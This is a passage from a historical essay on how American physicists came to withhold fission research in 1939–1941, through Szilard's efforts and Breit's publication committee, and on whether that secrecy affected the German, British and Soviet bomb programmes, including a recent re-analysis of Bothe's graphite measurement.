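Physicists also had not yet found the most important secrets. In the spring of 1939 they pictured an atomic bomb as many tons of natural uranium, and Weart considers Bohr, Fermi and the French entirely correct that nobody was likely to build one soon. Hardly anyone had thought seriously about separating a large quantity of uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium.

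Szilard came to a similar view. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he very much regretted the lack of a policy that everyone accepted, but that as far as he could see, "the really dangerous questions" had not come up yet. If they did, it might be possible to stop certain types of publication and so establish "a sort of second line of defense".

In a memorandum of 15 August on the prospects for atomic energy and the need to secure uranium, Szilard wrote that physicists had abandoned the attempt to withhold publication because certain French laboratories opposed it, despite a favourable response in America and England. With the experience they had gained, he wrote, they could revive it whenever necessary. All the chain reactions studied so far relied on slow neutrons, but he believed that one using fast neutrons would make it easy to build extremely dangerous bombs. If experiments showed that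 such a reaction would work, he thought scientists should arrange to stop publishing on it.

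## How American physicists came to censor themselves, 1939–1941

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on almost anything else of possible military use. Physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing much as before. In January 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton published a review of the new field that cited nearly a hundred papers from its first year. By the end of that summer, American physicists were withholding nearly all their important fission results from publication, although no law required it.

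### Waiting for Washington

Szilard first looked to the government. In July 1939 he and Wigner visited Albert Einstein, who agreed to help and on 2 August signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. In October Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, and its other two members were Army and Navy officers. Szilard described the first meeting, on 21 October, in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. The Army's representative told the physicists that it was naive to expect a new explosive to matter much, because wars are won by morale, not weapons. Wigner replied that in that case the Army could perhaps manage with a smaller budget. The officer then promised them money for graphite.

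Five days later, Szilard (1939) raised the question of secrecy with Briggs in a letter sent with *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*. He wrote that some results on uranium might be better left unpublished, but that a young physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to make that sacrifice without compensation. He suggested supplementing such a physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. He said the idea came from his experience in March 1939, and Weart presumes that he was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. In May 1940 Szilard wanted $15,000 to start work at once. About $12,000 of that would pay a year's salaries, set somewhat above the normal rate to make up for the damage to his collaborators' careers.

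The proposal offered young physicists help that the 1939 scheme had not, but Briggs's committee did not take it up. By February 1940 Szilard had heard nothing more from Washington. He later called it incredible that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

The committee met again on 27 April 1940. Briggs had first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret, and they attended only after Alexander Sachs, the economist who had taken Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, protested. Szilard asked once more for a policy on publication. Admiral Harold Bowen, the head of the Naval Research Laboratory, who attended as an observer, suggested that the scientists working on uranium form an association and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves. According to Weart, Szilard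 could get no other response, and the government itself would do nothing.

Bowen may only have wanted to get rid of the problem, but his suggestion allowed Szilard to present secrecy as an admiral's proposal, made at an official meeting. Szilard did so a month later, when he asked the Columbia chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, to head a committee on publication.

### The papers that physicists held back

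By then Szilard was already withholding a paper of his own, *Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon*. He had calculated in detail how a reactor made of uranium and graphite would behave, and concluded that it would very probably work. In his October memorandum to Briggs he had described a reactor of this kind, with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in a block of about 100 tons of graphite, four metres on each side. Fermi had done the calculation for an even mixture of the two materials, but Szilard did it for lumps of uranium arranged in a lattice, which he considered the better design. Weart believes that the paper, if published, would have greatly stimulated work on reactors in several countries.

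Szilard also used the paper to put pressure on the government. In his reminiscences, he recalled telling Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and was also willing to take some action. Einstein wrote to Sachs on 7 March that the work would be published unless somebody held it up, and Sachs forwarded the letter to Roosevelt. Szilard's letters to the *Physical Review* fit this plan. On 6 February he sent a short version and asked that the printers wait for his telegram. When he sent the full paper on 14 February, he told John Tate, the editor, that officials might ask for a delay but probably would not. Tate accepted the paper in April and asked him to shorten it. On 23 May Szilard wrote that Briggs had now asked for a delay, and that Tate should hold both versions until nobody objected to publication.

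The government made one request for secrecy that spring, but only after Szilard had more or less invited it. It is hard to know whether he would have carried out his threat to publish the paper. He thought it would be dangerous in German hands, but he also thought it dangerous for the United States to do nothing.

In late April Szilard persuaded Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. It dealt with the absorption of neutrons in uranium, one of the main losses that a reactor designer has to calculate. Anderson was the kind of physicist Szilard had described to Briggs, at the start of his career and with little else to his name. He gave up publication before anyone had offered him anything in return.

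Fermi was harder to persuade. Columbia had bought graphite with the government's $6,000, and Fermi and Anderson used it to measure the absorption cross-section of carbon. Szilard's design depended on this number. A fast neutron has to hit about a hundred carbon nuclei before it slows down enough, so even a small chance of absorption at each collision could stop the chain reaction. The measured value was extremely small. Szilard had told Briggs that everybody would want to start at once if this happened, and that there would be no point in building a reactor if carbon absorbed a lot.

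Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested keeping the value secret. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But the next time Szilard came by, Fermi said that Pegram had visited and thought the value should not be published. "From that point on, secrecy was on," Szilard recalled. Weart thinks this decision might conceivably have affected the course of the war, because German physicists later got the value wrong.

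Pegram had decided the opposite in April 1939. It is not clear why he changed his mind, but he had been at the meeting on 27 April and had heard Bowen leave the matter to the physicists. Fermi, who had measured the most valuable result that Szilard's campaign kept secret in 1940, does not seem to have changed his mind. He accepted Pegram's judgement, as he had accepted a majority vote in 1939.

The next paper came from outside Szilard's circle. On 27 May, Turner sent Szilard a draft note for the *Physical Review* about getting atomic energy from uranium-238 (Turner, 1940, *Letter to Leo Szilard*). Turner argued that the neutrons uranium-238 absorbs in a reactor would not be wasted, because they would turn it by steps into a new element, plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this.

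Turner suspected that the idea was too speculative to do harm, but he left that for others to judge. He also wondered what the physicists were trying to keep secret, since newspapers had just covered the separation of uranium isotopes at length. Szilard realised, as Turner had not, that the new element offered a way to build a bomb without separating isotopes. He replied within days that his own paper was secret, which implied that some official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay the note.

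Turner's letter shows what Szilard had gained from the failure of 1939. American physicists now knew him as the man who worried about fission papers, so they knew to send him a paper if they had doubts about publishing it, though this did not help with papers whose authors had no doubts.

### The paper that got out

On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces element 93, later named neptunium. Making element 93 was the first step in the process Turner had described less than three weeks earlier. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and did not see that their work had anything to do with fission.

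Scientists interested in fission protested, some from as far away as Britain. The letter did not reveal everything, since nobody had yet shown that the next element, 94, would split. On 12 July Szilard wrote to Lawrence that if Berkeley found that the new substance split when it absorbed slow neutrons, the laboratory should keep this a closely guarded secret. If the cross-section was above a certain value, he added, this would be one of the most important single facts about chain reactions. He did not give his reasons, because he did not know whether anyone at Berkeley was working on the question, but he offered to send them privately or through official channels.

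Such a warning was itself risky, because Szilard could not ask Lawrence to hide the result without telling him which measurement mattered, and that would give Berkeley the idea if nobody there had already thought of it. He trusted the laboratory, and the risk was probably small by then, since Turner had written to Lawrence the day before. On 6 August Szilard wrote again, mainly about newspapers. He expected officials to ask for a delay if Berkeley sent such a result to the *Physical Review*, but a reporter could print it before anyone had the chance to ask.

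### Breit's committee

Szilard was confident about the journals largely because of Gregory Breit, a theoretical physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Breit had known Szilard and Wigner for years and had talked with them at length about secrecy. He had also just joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a seat in the physical sciences division of the National Research Council, the Academy's working arm. At a division meeting, he proposed that scientists censor their own publications.

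Smyth and the Nuclear Museum date Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart places his breakthrough around the beginning of June. The two dates may refer to different steps. By 30 May Szilard knew that the division had appointed Breit, Pegram and the physicist Jesse Beams to look into uranium, so Breit probably made the proposal in April and began writing to editors in June.

The council set up a Reference Committee to control publication in every field of possible military interest, with subcommittees for particular subjects. Breit chaired the one on uranium, whose other members were Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Wigner. According to *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), the notes of a telephone interview, Breit described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Some people at the original meeting were sceptical, and one of them, Lee DuBridge, later admitted to Breit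 that he had been wrong.

Authors had little extra to do under the system and submitted papers to journals as usual. If an editor doubted that a paper was safe to print, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the main committee. Breit usually posted it to all the members of the subcommittee for their opinions and then told the editor their decision. They let harmless papers through, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of people working on the subject, who could use and criticise the results. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

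Weart says Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks. Smyth also calls the arrangement very successful and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. Smyth was writing an official history and had reason to be generous, but Weart, working from private papers thirty years later, reached much the same conclusion. The number of papers Breit received is a poor measure of how well the system worked, because it soon fell almost to zero as physicists left for war work. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and added that the *Physical Review* had so little new, non-secret research to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

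Szilard had been designing a different system, and on 30 May he proposed to Urey that a committee keep a register of trustworthy scientists, who could discuss uranium freely with one another but would promise not to discuss it with anyone else. Urey formed a committee that included Szilard, Fermi, Teller and Wigner, and wanted to give it little publicity because one of its purposes was to limit talk. When it met on 15 June, Briggs opened by announcing that the committee would be dissolved when the meeting ended. As Szilard remembered it, Briggs feared a congressional investigation if the government took advice from people who were not long-standing American citizens and spent a large sum on a project that failed.

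Szilard was not on Breit's subcommittee either. Breit recalled leaving Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him. Breit trusted the physicists he did consult without any official clearance, though someone in a high position worried about Hans Bethe, a German-born theorist at Cornell.

### Why the second attempt worked

The clearest difference from April 1939 was the war. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis". Szilard, too, thought that the invasion of Belgium and the Netherlands in May 1940 had changed physicists' attitudes. The war also removed much of the competition that had worried Joliot in 1939, because British and French physicists were no longer publishing on fission. An American who kept quiet was therefore less likely to lose the credit to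 a rival abroad.

The war alone did not lead American physicists to censor themselves. They published freely through its first eight months, and the letter from Berkeley appeared five weeks after the invasion of Belgium. McMillan and Abelson published it because they did not recognise the importance of what they had found, not because they refused to cooperate, so patriotism would not have stopped them. Breit addressed this problem by giving editors a place to send doubtful papers before publication, where a group of specialists could judge them. Authors no longer had to join a scheme, or even know that one existed, for their papers to be checked.

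This also made it harder for a single refusal to bring down the whole plan, as one team's had in 1939. In 1940 an American who wanted to publish had to get past an editor, and the important editors had agreed to cooperate. The system still had gaps, because an editor might not notice that a paper was sensitive, and an author could talk to a newspaper or send the work abroad.

Breit's position also made the request easier to accept. The French had thought the 1939 plan was the work of two refugees, but in 1940 editors heard from a member of the National Academy who was writing for one of its committees. Some were surprised, according to Weart, but they agreed. Breit had sent the letters on his own initiative, so he had less formal authority than the editors may have assumed.

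The effect of promising later credit is harder to judge. Szilard, Anderson, Fermi and Turner had all held back their work before Breit made the promise, and Szilard's plan for extra salaries seems to have played no part. When Columbia put Szilard on its payroll in November 1940, it set his salary low, at $4,000 a year, in case the project came to nothing. The promise of credit probably mattered more to people who entered the field later and had no personal tie to Szilard. It cost nothing and addressed a complaint that everyone involved had taken seriously in 1939.

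### From voluntary to military secrecy

In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein divides the growth of nuclear secrecy into four stages. First, individuals such as Szilard and Anderson censored themselves. Then came what he calls "community censorship", run through the physics journals. From 1940 the government's civilian research agencies took over, and secrecy became military when the Army took charge of the bomb project. He thinks the change was gradual, from 1939 to 1943, and followed the growth of the project.

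The second and third stages overlapped almost completely. In June 1940, just as Breit was writing to editors, Roosevelt put the Uranium Committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Five of the reorganised Uranium Committee's seven members (Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Beams and Breit) also sat on Breit's censorship subcommittee, whose sixth member was Wigner. No law or order required the censorship, and in that sense Weart is right that physicists ran it with no government participation. But Briggs was a government official, and from that summer most of the people who judged fission papers also advised the government on which fission research to fund.

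Government funding completed the change, because a physicist working for the government no longer had a purely private choice about publishing. Columbia's first contract, for $40,000, took effect in November 1940. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects, worth about $300,000 in total, at universities and companies across the country. According to Smyth, Breit's arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, though by then it was hardly needed.

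The scientists who had started the censorship lost control of it. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt and Bush agreed to confine discussion of general policy to six people: the president, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and his colleague James Conant. Szilard, who sat on technical subcommittees, was not included. In 1936 he had hoped that secrecy would give scientists some influence over a dangerous invention, but under the much stricter secrecy of 1941 a handful of officials held that influence.

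Military secrecy also restricted what scientists inside the project could learn. Breit's committee had passed sensitive papers to the people who could use them. According to *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the colour of a badge at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, showed what its wearer was entitled to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, Breit supervised early work on the bomb's design but resigned within about a year, frustrated by slow progress and breaches of security.

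Wellerstein told Grace that the people who set up the early stages of secrecy expected it to be temporary, and that even the Army's planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Much of it never ended. The physicists had planned how to start withholding papers and credit their authors, but they had no say over when the secrecy would end.

### Was the promise of priority kept?

The discovery of plutonium is the best test of this self-censorship. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent the *Physical Review* a letter from Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and made neptunium (element 93), some of which seemed to decay into element 94 (plutonium). In March Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy sent a second letter confirming the discovery. The journal kept both letters in its files instead of publishing them, although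 McMillan had published the discovery of element 93 without hesitation seven months before the first letter.

Both letters appeared in April 1946. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reconstructs the decision from the journal's archive. On 5 March Tate sent Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of eighteen voluntarily withheld papers that he was sending to press. Condon agreed but was nervous about the current spy scare, so Tate consulted Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassifying the bomb project's research. When Tolman replied, it was almost too late to stop the letters. He said that such an article belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor had any legal duty to ask anyone's permission, though it would be prudent to ask.

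Another plutonium paper by Kennedy and his colleagues appeared later that year. According to the notice printed with it, which Bernstein reproduces, the relevant date was the date of receipt, the authors had voluntarily withheld the letter until the end of the war, and some passages had been cut to meet declassification rules. So the authors had their dates recognized after about five years, but their papers were not always printed in full. Seaborg and McMillan still received credit, sharing the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

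Szilard had more trouble with the reactor paper. When Tate wrote to him about it in the spring of 1946, Szilard was eager to publish, but he thought an author should not have to decide whether a paper was safe for national defence. The editors rejected his revised version and offered to print the original. He then asked them to change its date from 16 to 21 February 1940, because he had corrected one page after sending it in. As proof he had a postmarked copy of the new page, which he had posted to himself at the time. Tate agreed, but in August Szilard reported that the Army had asked him not to publish for the time being and had mentioned objections from the Patent Office. The paper eventually came out as a declassified government report.

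## What publication and silence did to rival bomb programmes

Szilard assumed that publishing results would help Germany build a bomb and that withholding them would slow it down. Historians can test both assumptions because Allied investigators collected almost 400 secret reports from the German uranium project at the end of the war. There is fairly good evidence that publication spread official interest in fission, but the evidence that silence held Germany back is weaker than most accounts suggest. Work since 2025 has weakened the best-known example of this, Fermi's measurement of graphite.

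### What the French papers set off

Weart traces several official programmes to the second French note, of 22 April 1939. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote to the War Office. In their letter, quoted on the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Harteck and Groth said that recent work in nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage".

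The dates do not fit the German part of this account very well. Joos wrote on 22 April, the day *Nature* printed the note. According to Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Joos wrote after hearing his colleague Wilhelm Hanle give a talk on the subject. The journal can hardly have reached Göttingen in time to prompt the talk. Harteck and Groth wrote on Monday 24 April, so they could possibly have seen it.

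The first French note, of 18 March, better explains both letters. It reported that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, also date the German Army's interest from then. They write that Erich Schumann, head of research at the Army Ordnance Office, immediately told his staff to collect everything published on fission and prepare a nuclear physics section.

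This matters for judging Joliot's refusal because the April note was the only paper he could still have withheld. The note's link to Thomson is plausible and fairly well supported, its link to Harteck is possible, and its link to Joos is very doubtful.

If German physicists had known only about fission, they would probably have written such letters later. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once fission was known, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. German physicists had worked out the theory of fission within days of reading Hahn and Strassmann's report. But until March 1939 a letter to a ministry would have rested on a guess. German physicists would have had to detect the neutrons from fission themselves, which had taken the teams in Paris and New York about two months.

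Harteck had a reason to write that had little to do with any particular discovery. He told an interviewer in 1967 that pure science got no support in Germany at the time: "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." He would probably have found another occasion to write before long. The idea was also reaching Germany by other routes. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* cites a *New York Times* headline of 30 April 1939 about an isotope blast rocking the earth. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute, published a long article in a German journal on the technical use of nuclear energy, and a popular version followed in a Berlin newspaper.

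A delay of a few months in the spring of 1939 would have made little difference to Germany, because the letters achieved little at first. The ministry's research council formed a small working group, later nicknamed the first Uranium Club, which began to collect uranium and banned its export. Harteck waited until 22 August for a favourable answer from the Army. Kant thinks the Army decided to take uranium seriously only that month, after Flügge's article, though Popp and de Klerk date its new nuclear section to 15 June. When war began in September, the Army took over the whole effort and called in the leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. It would very likely have done this anyway, since Flügge had described the possibilities in print.

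The consequences were larger in Britain. Thomson's early work led into a British effort whose secret MAUD report of 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible. As Ord tells it, the head of the American programme filed the report away until the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask what had become of it and persuaded Ernest Lawrence to press the case in Washington. So the April note may have done more for the American bomb than for the German one. The chain of causes is long, though, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the physicists who did most to convince the British government, might have made their calculations without Thomson.

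The weakest of these claims concerns the Soviet Union. Weart guesses from the timing that news of the French work may have led Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium.

### Bothe's graphite

The standard argument for secrecy concerns carbon's absorption cross-section, a measure of how readily it absorbs neutrons. According to the usual story, Fermi and Anderson found a very small value in the spring of 1940, and Columbia kept it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg mistakenly measured a much larger one. German physicists therefore gave up graphite and depended on heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway and was always in short supply. Had Columbia published its value, the Germans would have noticed the mistake.

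Heisenberg encouraged the belief, part of the standard story, that Bothe had made a mistake. In 1967 he told an interviewer that air between Bothe's graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement, because the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. Ord was still repeating the standard story in 2022.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) recalculates the results in the German reports with modern data. Bothe and Jensen had built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens electrographite, which they thought was probably the purest carbon made in quantity. They put a neutron source at the centre, lowered the sphere into water and measured the slow neutrons at different distances from the centre. Then they repeated the measurements with the sphere covered in cadmium, which stops slow neutrons. The difference between the two sets of readings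 showed how far slow neutrons from the water had spread into the graphite before it absorbed them.

This distance, the diffusion length L, gives the absorption cross-section σₐ:

σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

Here N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the scattering cross-section, which measures how likely a nucleus is to deflect a neutron. Heisenberg had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns, which would have given a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen found a length of 36 centimetres, which implied an absorption of 9.2 millibarns.

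Bothe and Jensen then tested whether impurities could account for the excess absorption. They burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite, which left 3.3 grams of ash, and pressed the ash into a disc. If the ash contained all the impurities needed to explain the result, the disc should have absorbed about 25% of the slow neutrons, but it absorbed about 7%. After subtracting the impurities' contribution, they attributed 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, to the carbon itself. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in Berlin, had calculated that a uranium and carbon reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns, even if it were infinitely large and lost none through its surface. Bothe and Jensen concluded that carbon was hardly usable unless the uranium was enriched.

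One of the two errors in this figure was the scattering cross-section. Bothe took it to be 4 barns, close to a value that Columbia physicists had published in 1935, but the modern value is 4.93. Calculating the absorption involves dividing by the scattering cross-section, so too small a value makes the absorption look too large. Park and colleagues recalculated the absorption of the graphite as about 7.7 millibarns. Fermi used nearly the same wrong scattering value, so the American wartime figures are also about a fifth too high.

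The other error was about boron, which absorbs slow neutrons hundreds of thousands of times as strongly as carbon. Some boron atoms sit inside the carbon crystals and escape as oxides when the carbon burns, but nobody fully understood this until the 1950s. Bothe reasoned that any boron would stay in the ash, because an impurity that had survived a furnace at 2,400°C would not boil off at the much lower temperature of burning. A colleague had also looked for boron in an earlier sample of electrographite and found none.

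Hanle came close to the right answer within three months. In April 1941 he reported that Siemens electrographite contained between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms, enough to explain much of Bothe's result, and suggested that some boron had escaped during burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed the figure to about 7 per million. When Park and colleagues simulated graphite with Hanle's impurities, they got an absorption within 1% of Bothe's corrected measurement. This agreement between two independent experiments is good evidence that both were sound. The simulation also counts against Heisenberg's explanation, since even 1% of air between the blocks would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns.

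German graphite really was worse than American graphite, as the recalculated figures show:

| Material | Absorption as reported in wartime (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as the equivalent amount of boron (parts per million by mass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
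| AGOT, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon (modern value) | – | about 3.2 | – |

The difference came mainly from the raw material. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, a solid left over from processing coal or oil. Siemens imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, then increasingly used coke made from coal. In the winter of 1941–42, American physicists learned that the Speer company in Pennsylvania was using an unusually pure petroleum coke from a nearby refiner. In May 1942, a test reactor with the new graphite reached k = 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. National Carbon then made the purer AGOT grade from the same coke in hotter furnaces. Heat removes many metal compounds but not boron. Park and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to the coke.

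Until then the Americans had been stuck on the same problem as Bothe. In January 1941 Fermi burned some Speer graphite and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as the graphite's measured boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped as vapour. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon, replied that the loss should be small and that further work was not worthwhile. In a funding request the next month, Szilard described beryllium and heavy water as more promising than graphite.

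### What Fermi's number would have told Germany

In the spring of 1940, Columbia withheld its value for carbon's neutron absorption cross-section, 3.0 millibarns. Heisenberg had estimated the same figure in December 1939, and German physicists were already using it. In March 1940 Joos called carbon the most promising way to a chain reaction, provided it was pure enough, and in June Bothe recommended further experiments with it. Fermi's paper would have confirmed their hopes for carbon if they had seen it that summer.

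Fermi's number was also partly luck. It is close to the modern value for pure carbon, but his graphite was an ordinary commercial grade that should have had an absorption cross-section above 5 millibarns. Park and colleagues think errors in the method almost certainly made the graphite seem less absorbent than it was. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

Publishing Fermi's measurement could still have made a difference in January 1941. Bothe would have had to explain why his graphite absorbed more than twice as many neutrons as Fermi's, and an impurity was the obvious likely cause. He might have looked harder for boron or paid more attention to Hanle, whose results he apparently never learned of directly. That would have brought the explanation forward by perhaps three months, or by a year if Hanle's first report had little influence.

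But German officials did learn of the boron, and they rejected graphite anyway. In its February 1942 review, the Army Ordnance Office acknowledged that Bothe's sample had contained a little boron and that carbon probably absorbed less than he had measured. It ruled carbon out because purer material was "practically impossible" to produce. Coke was short, the steel industry needed it, and the Army now wanted only projects that would help in the current war. Publishing Fermi's measurement would not have solved the problem of producing purer carbon. A German reference article of 1942 mistakenly printed 3 millibarns for carbon and credited the figure to Bothe. The misprint is a poor test of what Fermi's paper would have done, since the people in charge knew Bothe's real result, but it shows that publishing one figure could have little effect by then.

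Park and colleagues have a strong case that Bothe's measurement was reasonable and his graphite unsuitable, but a weaker one that Germany could not have found better material. In 1940 and 1942 Joos and Hanle found almost no boron in some carbon made from sugar, though a reactor would have needed hundreds of tons of such carbon. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied purer graphite. Park and colleagues answer that he probably meant heat treatment, which would have left the boron in place.

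Popp and de Klerk, specialists on the German project, have also changed their minds about its choice of heavy water. In 2023 they called the choice scientifically unconvincing and thought it had delayed the project by two years. They cited a 1980 analysis by the reactor expert Lothar Koester, which found that a reactor with Bothe's graphite would have worked if it were large enough. Park and colleagues cite what is apparently the same analysis to show that such a reactor would have been impractically large. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026), Popp, de Klerk and the physicist Cameron Reed accept the new findings and call the choice of heavy water correct. They go too far in calling Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", since his figure for pure carbon was more than double the true one.

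It is not certain that Bothe's measurement decided the matter, and no document records the decision. Popp and colleagues date it to May 1940, eight months before Bothe's experiment, but they also say it was based on the experiment. Kant gives several reasons for it, including Heisenberg's calculation that a carbon reactor would need much more material and the failure of an experiment by Harteck in the spring of 1940. Harteck had borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide to use as a moderator and asked for as much uranium as possible, but he received only 185 kilograms. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation suggesting that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have produced a chain reaction. If Harteck had received that much, Germany might have had a working carbon-based reactor before anyone measured graphite properly.

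The claim that secrecy about graphite altered the war rests on weak evidence. Secrecy may have delayed Germany, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision. It had a clearer effect on Britain, an ally. Weart notes that the French physicists who escaped to England brought their preference for heavy water with them, and that the British then thought carbon an unlikely choice. Ord says the Americans later had to correct the British.

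### Papers that rivals read, and papers they missed

Ord points out that two useful papers appeared in prominent journals, but that the countries that most needed them seem not to have noticed. One was a Soviet paper on graphite and heavy water as moderators, which he says the *Physical Review* published in 1940. The other was McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium.

If the first example is right, it matters to the graphite argument because a favourable assessment of graphite was in print and neither German nor British physicists changed course because of it. Ord does not give the Soviet figure or cite the paper, so it is hard to tell how much a reader in Berlin could have learned from it.

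The second example is wrong in Germany's case. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a theorist who worked closely with Heisenberg, came up with the idea of plutonium almost correctly on his own. In a secret report of 17 July 1940, he used the theory of fission that Bohr and John Wheeler had published in September 1939 to argue that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into element 93, which would split as readily as uranium-235 and could serve as an explosive. But element 93 decays too quickly to use in a bomb. The issue of the *Physical Review* with McMillan and Abelson's letter reached Berlin in July or August, according to Popp and de Klerk, and from it the Germans learned that element 93 decays into a long-lived element 94, which was the element they wanted.

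If the *Physical Review* had printed Turner's note on plutonium that summer, it would have reached Berlin at about the time Weizsäcker wrote his own report, so withholding it gained little or no time against Germany. The neptunium letter did give the enemy valuable information, as the physicists who protested had feared.

Yet the Germans made almost no use of it. The Army's review of February 1942 drew on 135 secret reports, and Popp and de Klerk could not find one about element 94. The subject appears only in an appendix and in general remarks. Friedrich Houtermans, who worked in a separate private laboratory, predicted in 1941 that an element heavier than 93 would be better for fission, but his work never entered the main project. Kurt Starke of Hahn's institute detected element 93 and published the result in 1942, so German censors let through the kind of paper that Allied physicists had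 protested about.

Germany's main practical obstacle was the lack of a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral. Scientists needed one to study plutonium before a reactor existed. Nine were running in the United States in 1939. Apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn, Germany had none until Bothe's began operating in 1944. Popp and de Klerk claim that German scientists did not even try to study plutonium. Kant mentions an exception, Starke, who looked for it without success in 1943 and 1944, using Joliot's cyclotron in occupied Paris.

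Ord's example holds up better for the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists learned about plutonium from spies in 1943, and only then looked up the neptunium letter, which had been in print for three years, and found some further details in it. They needed to know about plutonium before they could see why the letter mattered.

Ord's account also suggests that the secret in Szilard's unpublished reactor paper was more useful than Fermi's number. Soviet physicists assumed that the uranium and the moderator had to be evenly mixed. In 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would not work without enriched uranium, so they set graphite aside, although they had judged it correctly. Szilard's paper instead described a lattice of uranium lumps. Soviet physicists found the lattice almost immediately after spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. If Szilard had published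 and they had read the paper, they might have found it three years earlier. They would still have had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and the German invasion of June 1941 would still have interrupted their work.

The lattice mattered less in Germany. Physicists there already knew that separate layers of uranium and moderator worked better than a mixture, and Heisenberg kept to layers for most of the war because they were easier to calculate. Kurt Diebner, the Army's physicist, used suspended uranium cubes, which worked better than layers. He had suggested a lattice earlier, but Heisenberg's group did not adopt one until its last experiment, in early 1945.

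### What could be read from an empty journal

Censorship could itself alert careful readers, who might notice that journals had suddenly stopped printing papers on an important subject. Szilard and Breit do not seem to have planned for this. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German physics journals contained nothing about fission. He concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and asked Stalin to act. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, summarised the letter after a Moscow newspaper printed it in full.

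Flerov was well placed to notice the silence. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without absorbing a neutron, and the *Physical Review* published their report in 1940. The report drew no response, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, which attributes this to deliberate secrecy. The blog gives no direct evidence for this explanation, but the American censorship was beginning at about that time.

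Ord says the Soviets drew this inference in 1940, when the names of well-known physicists began to disappear from the journals. That date is probably two years too early. American papers on fission had only just stopped in the summer of 1940, and both Pais and the Nuclear Museum date Flerov's letter to 1942.

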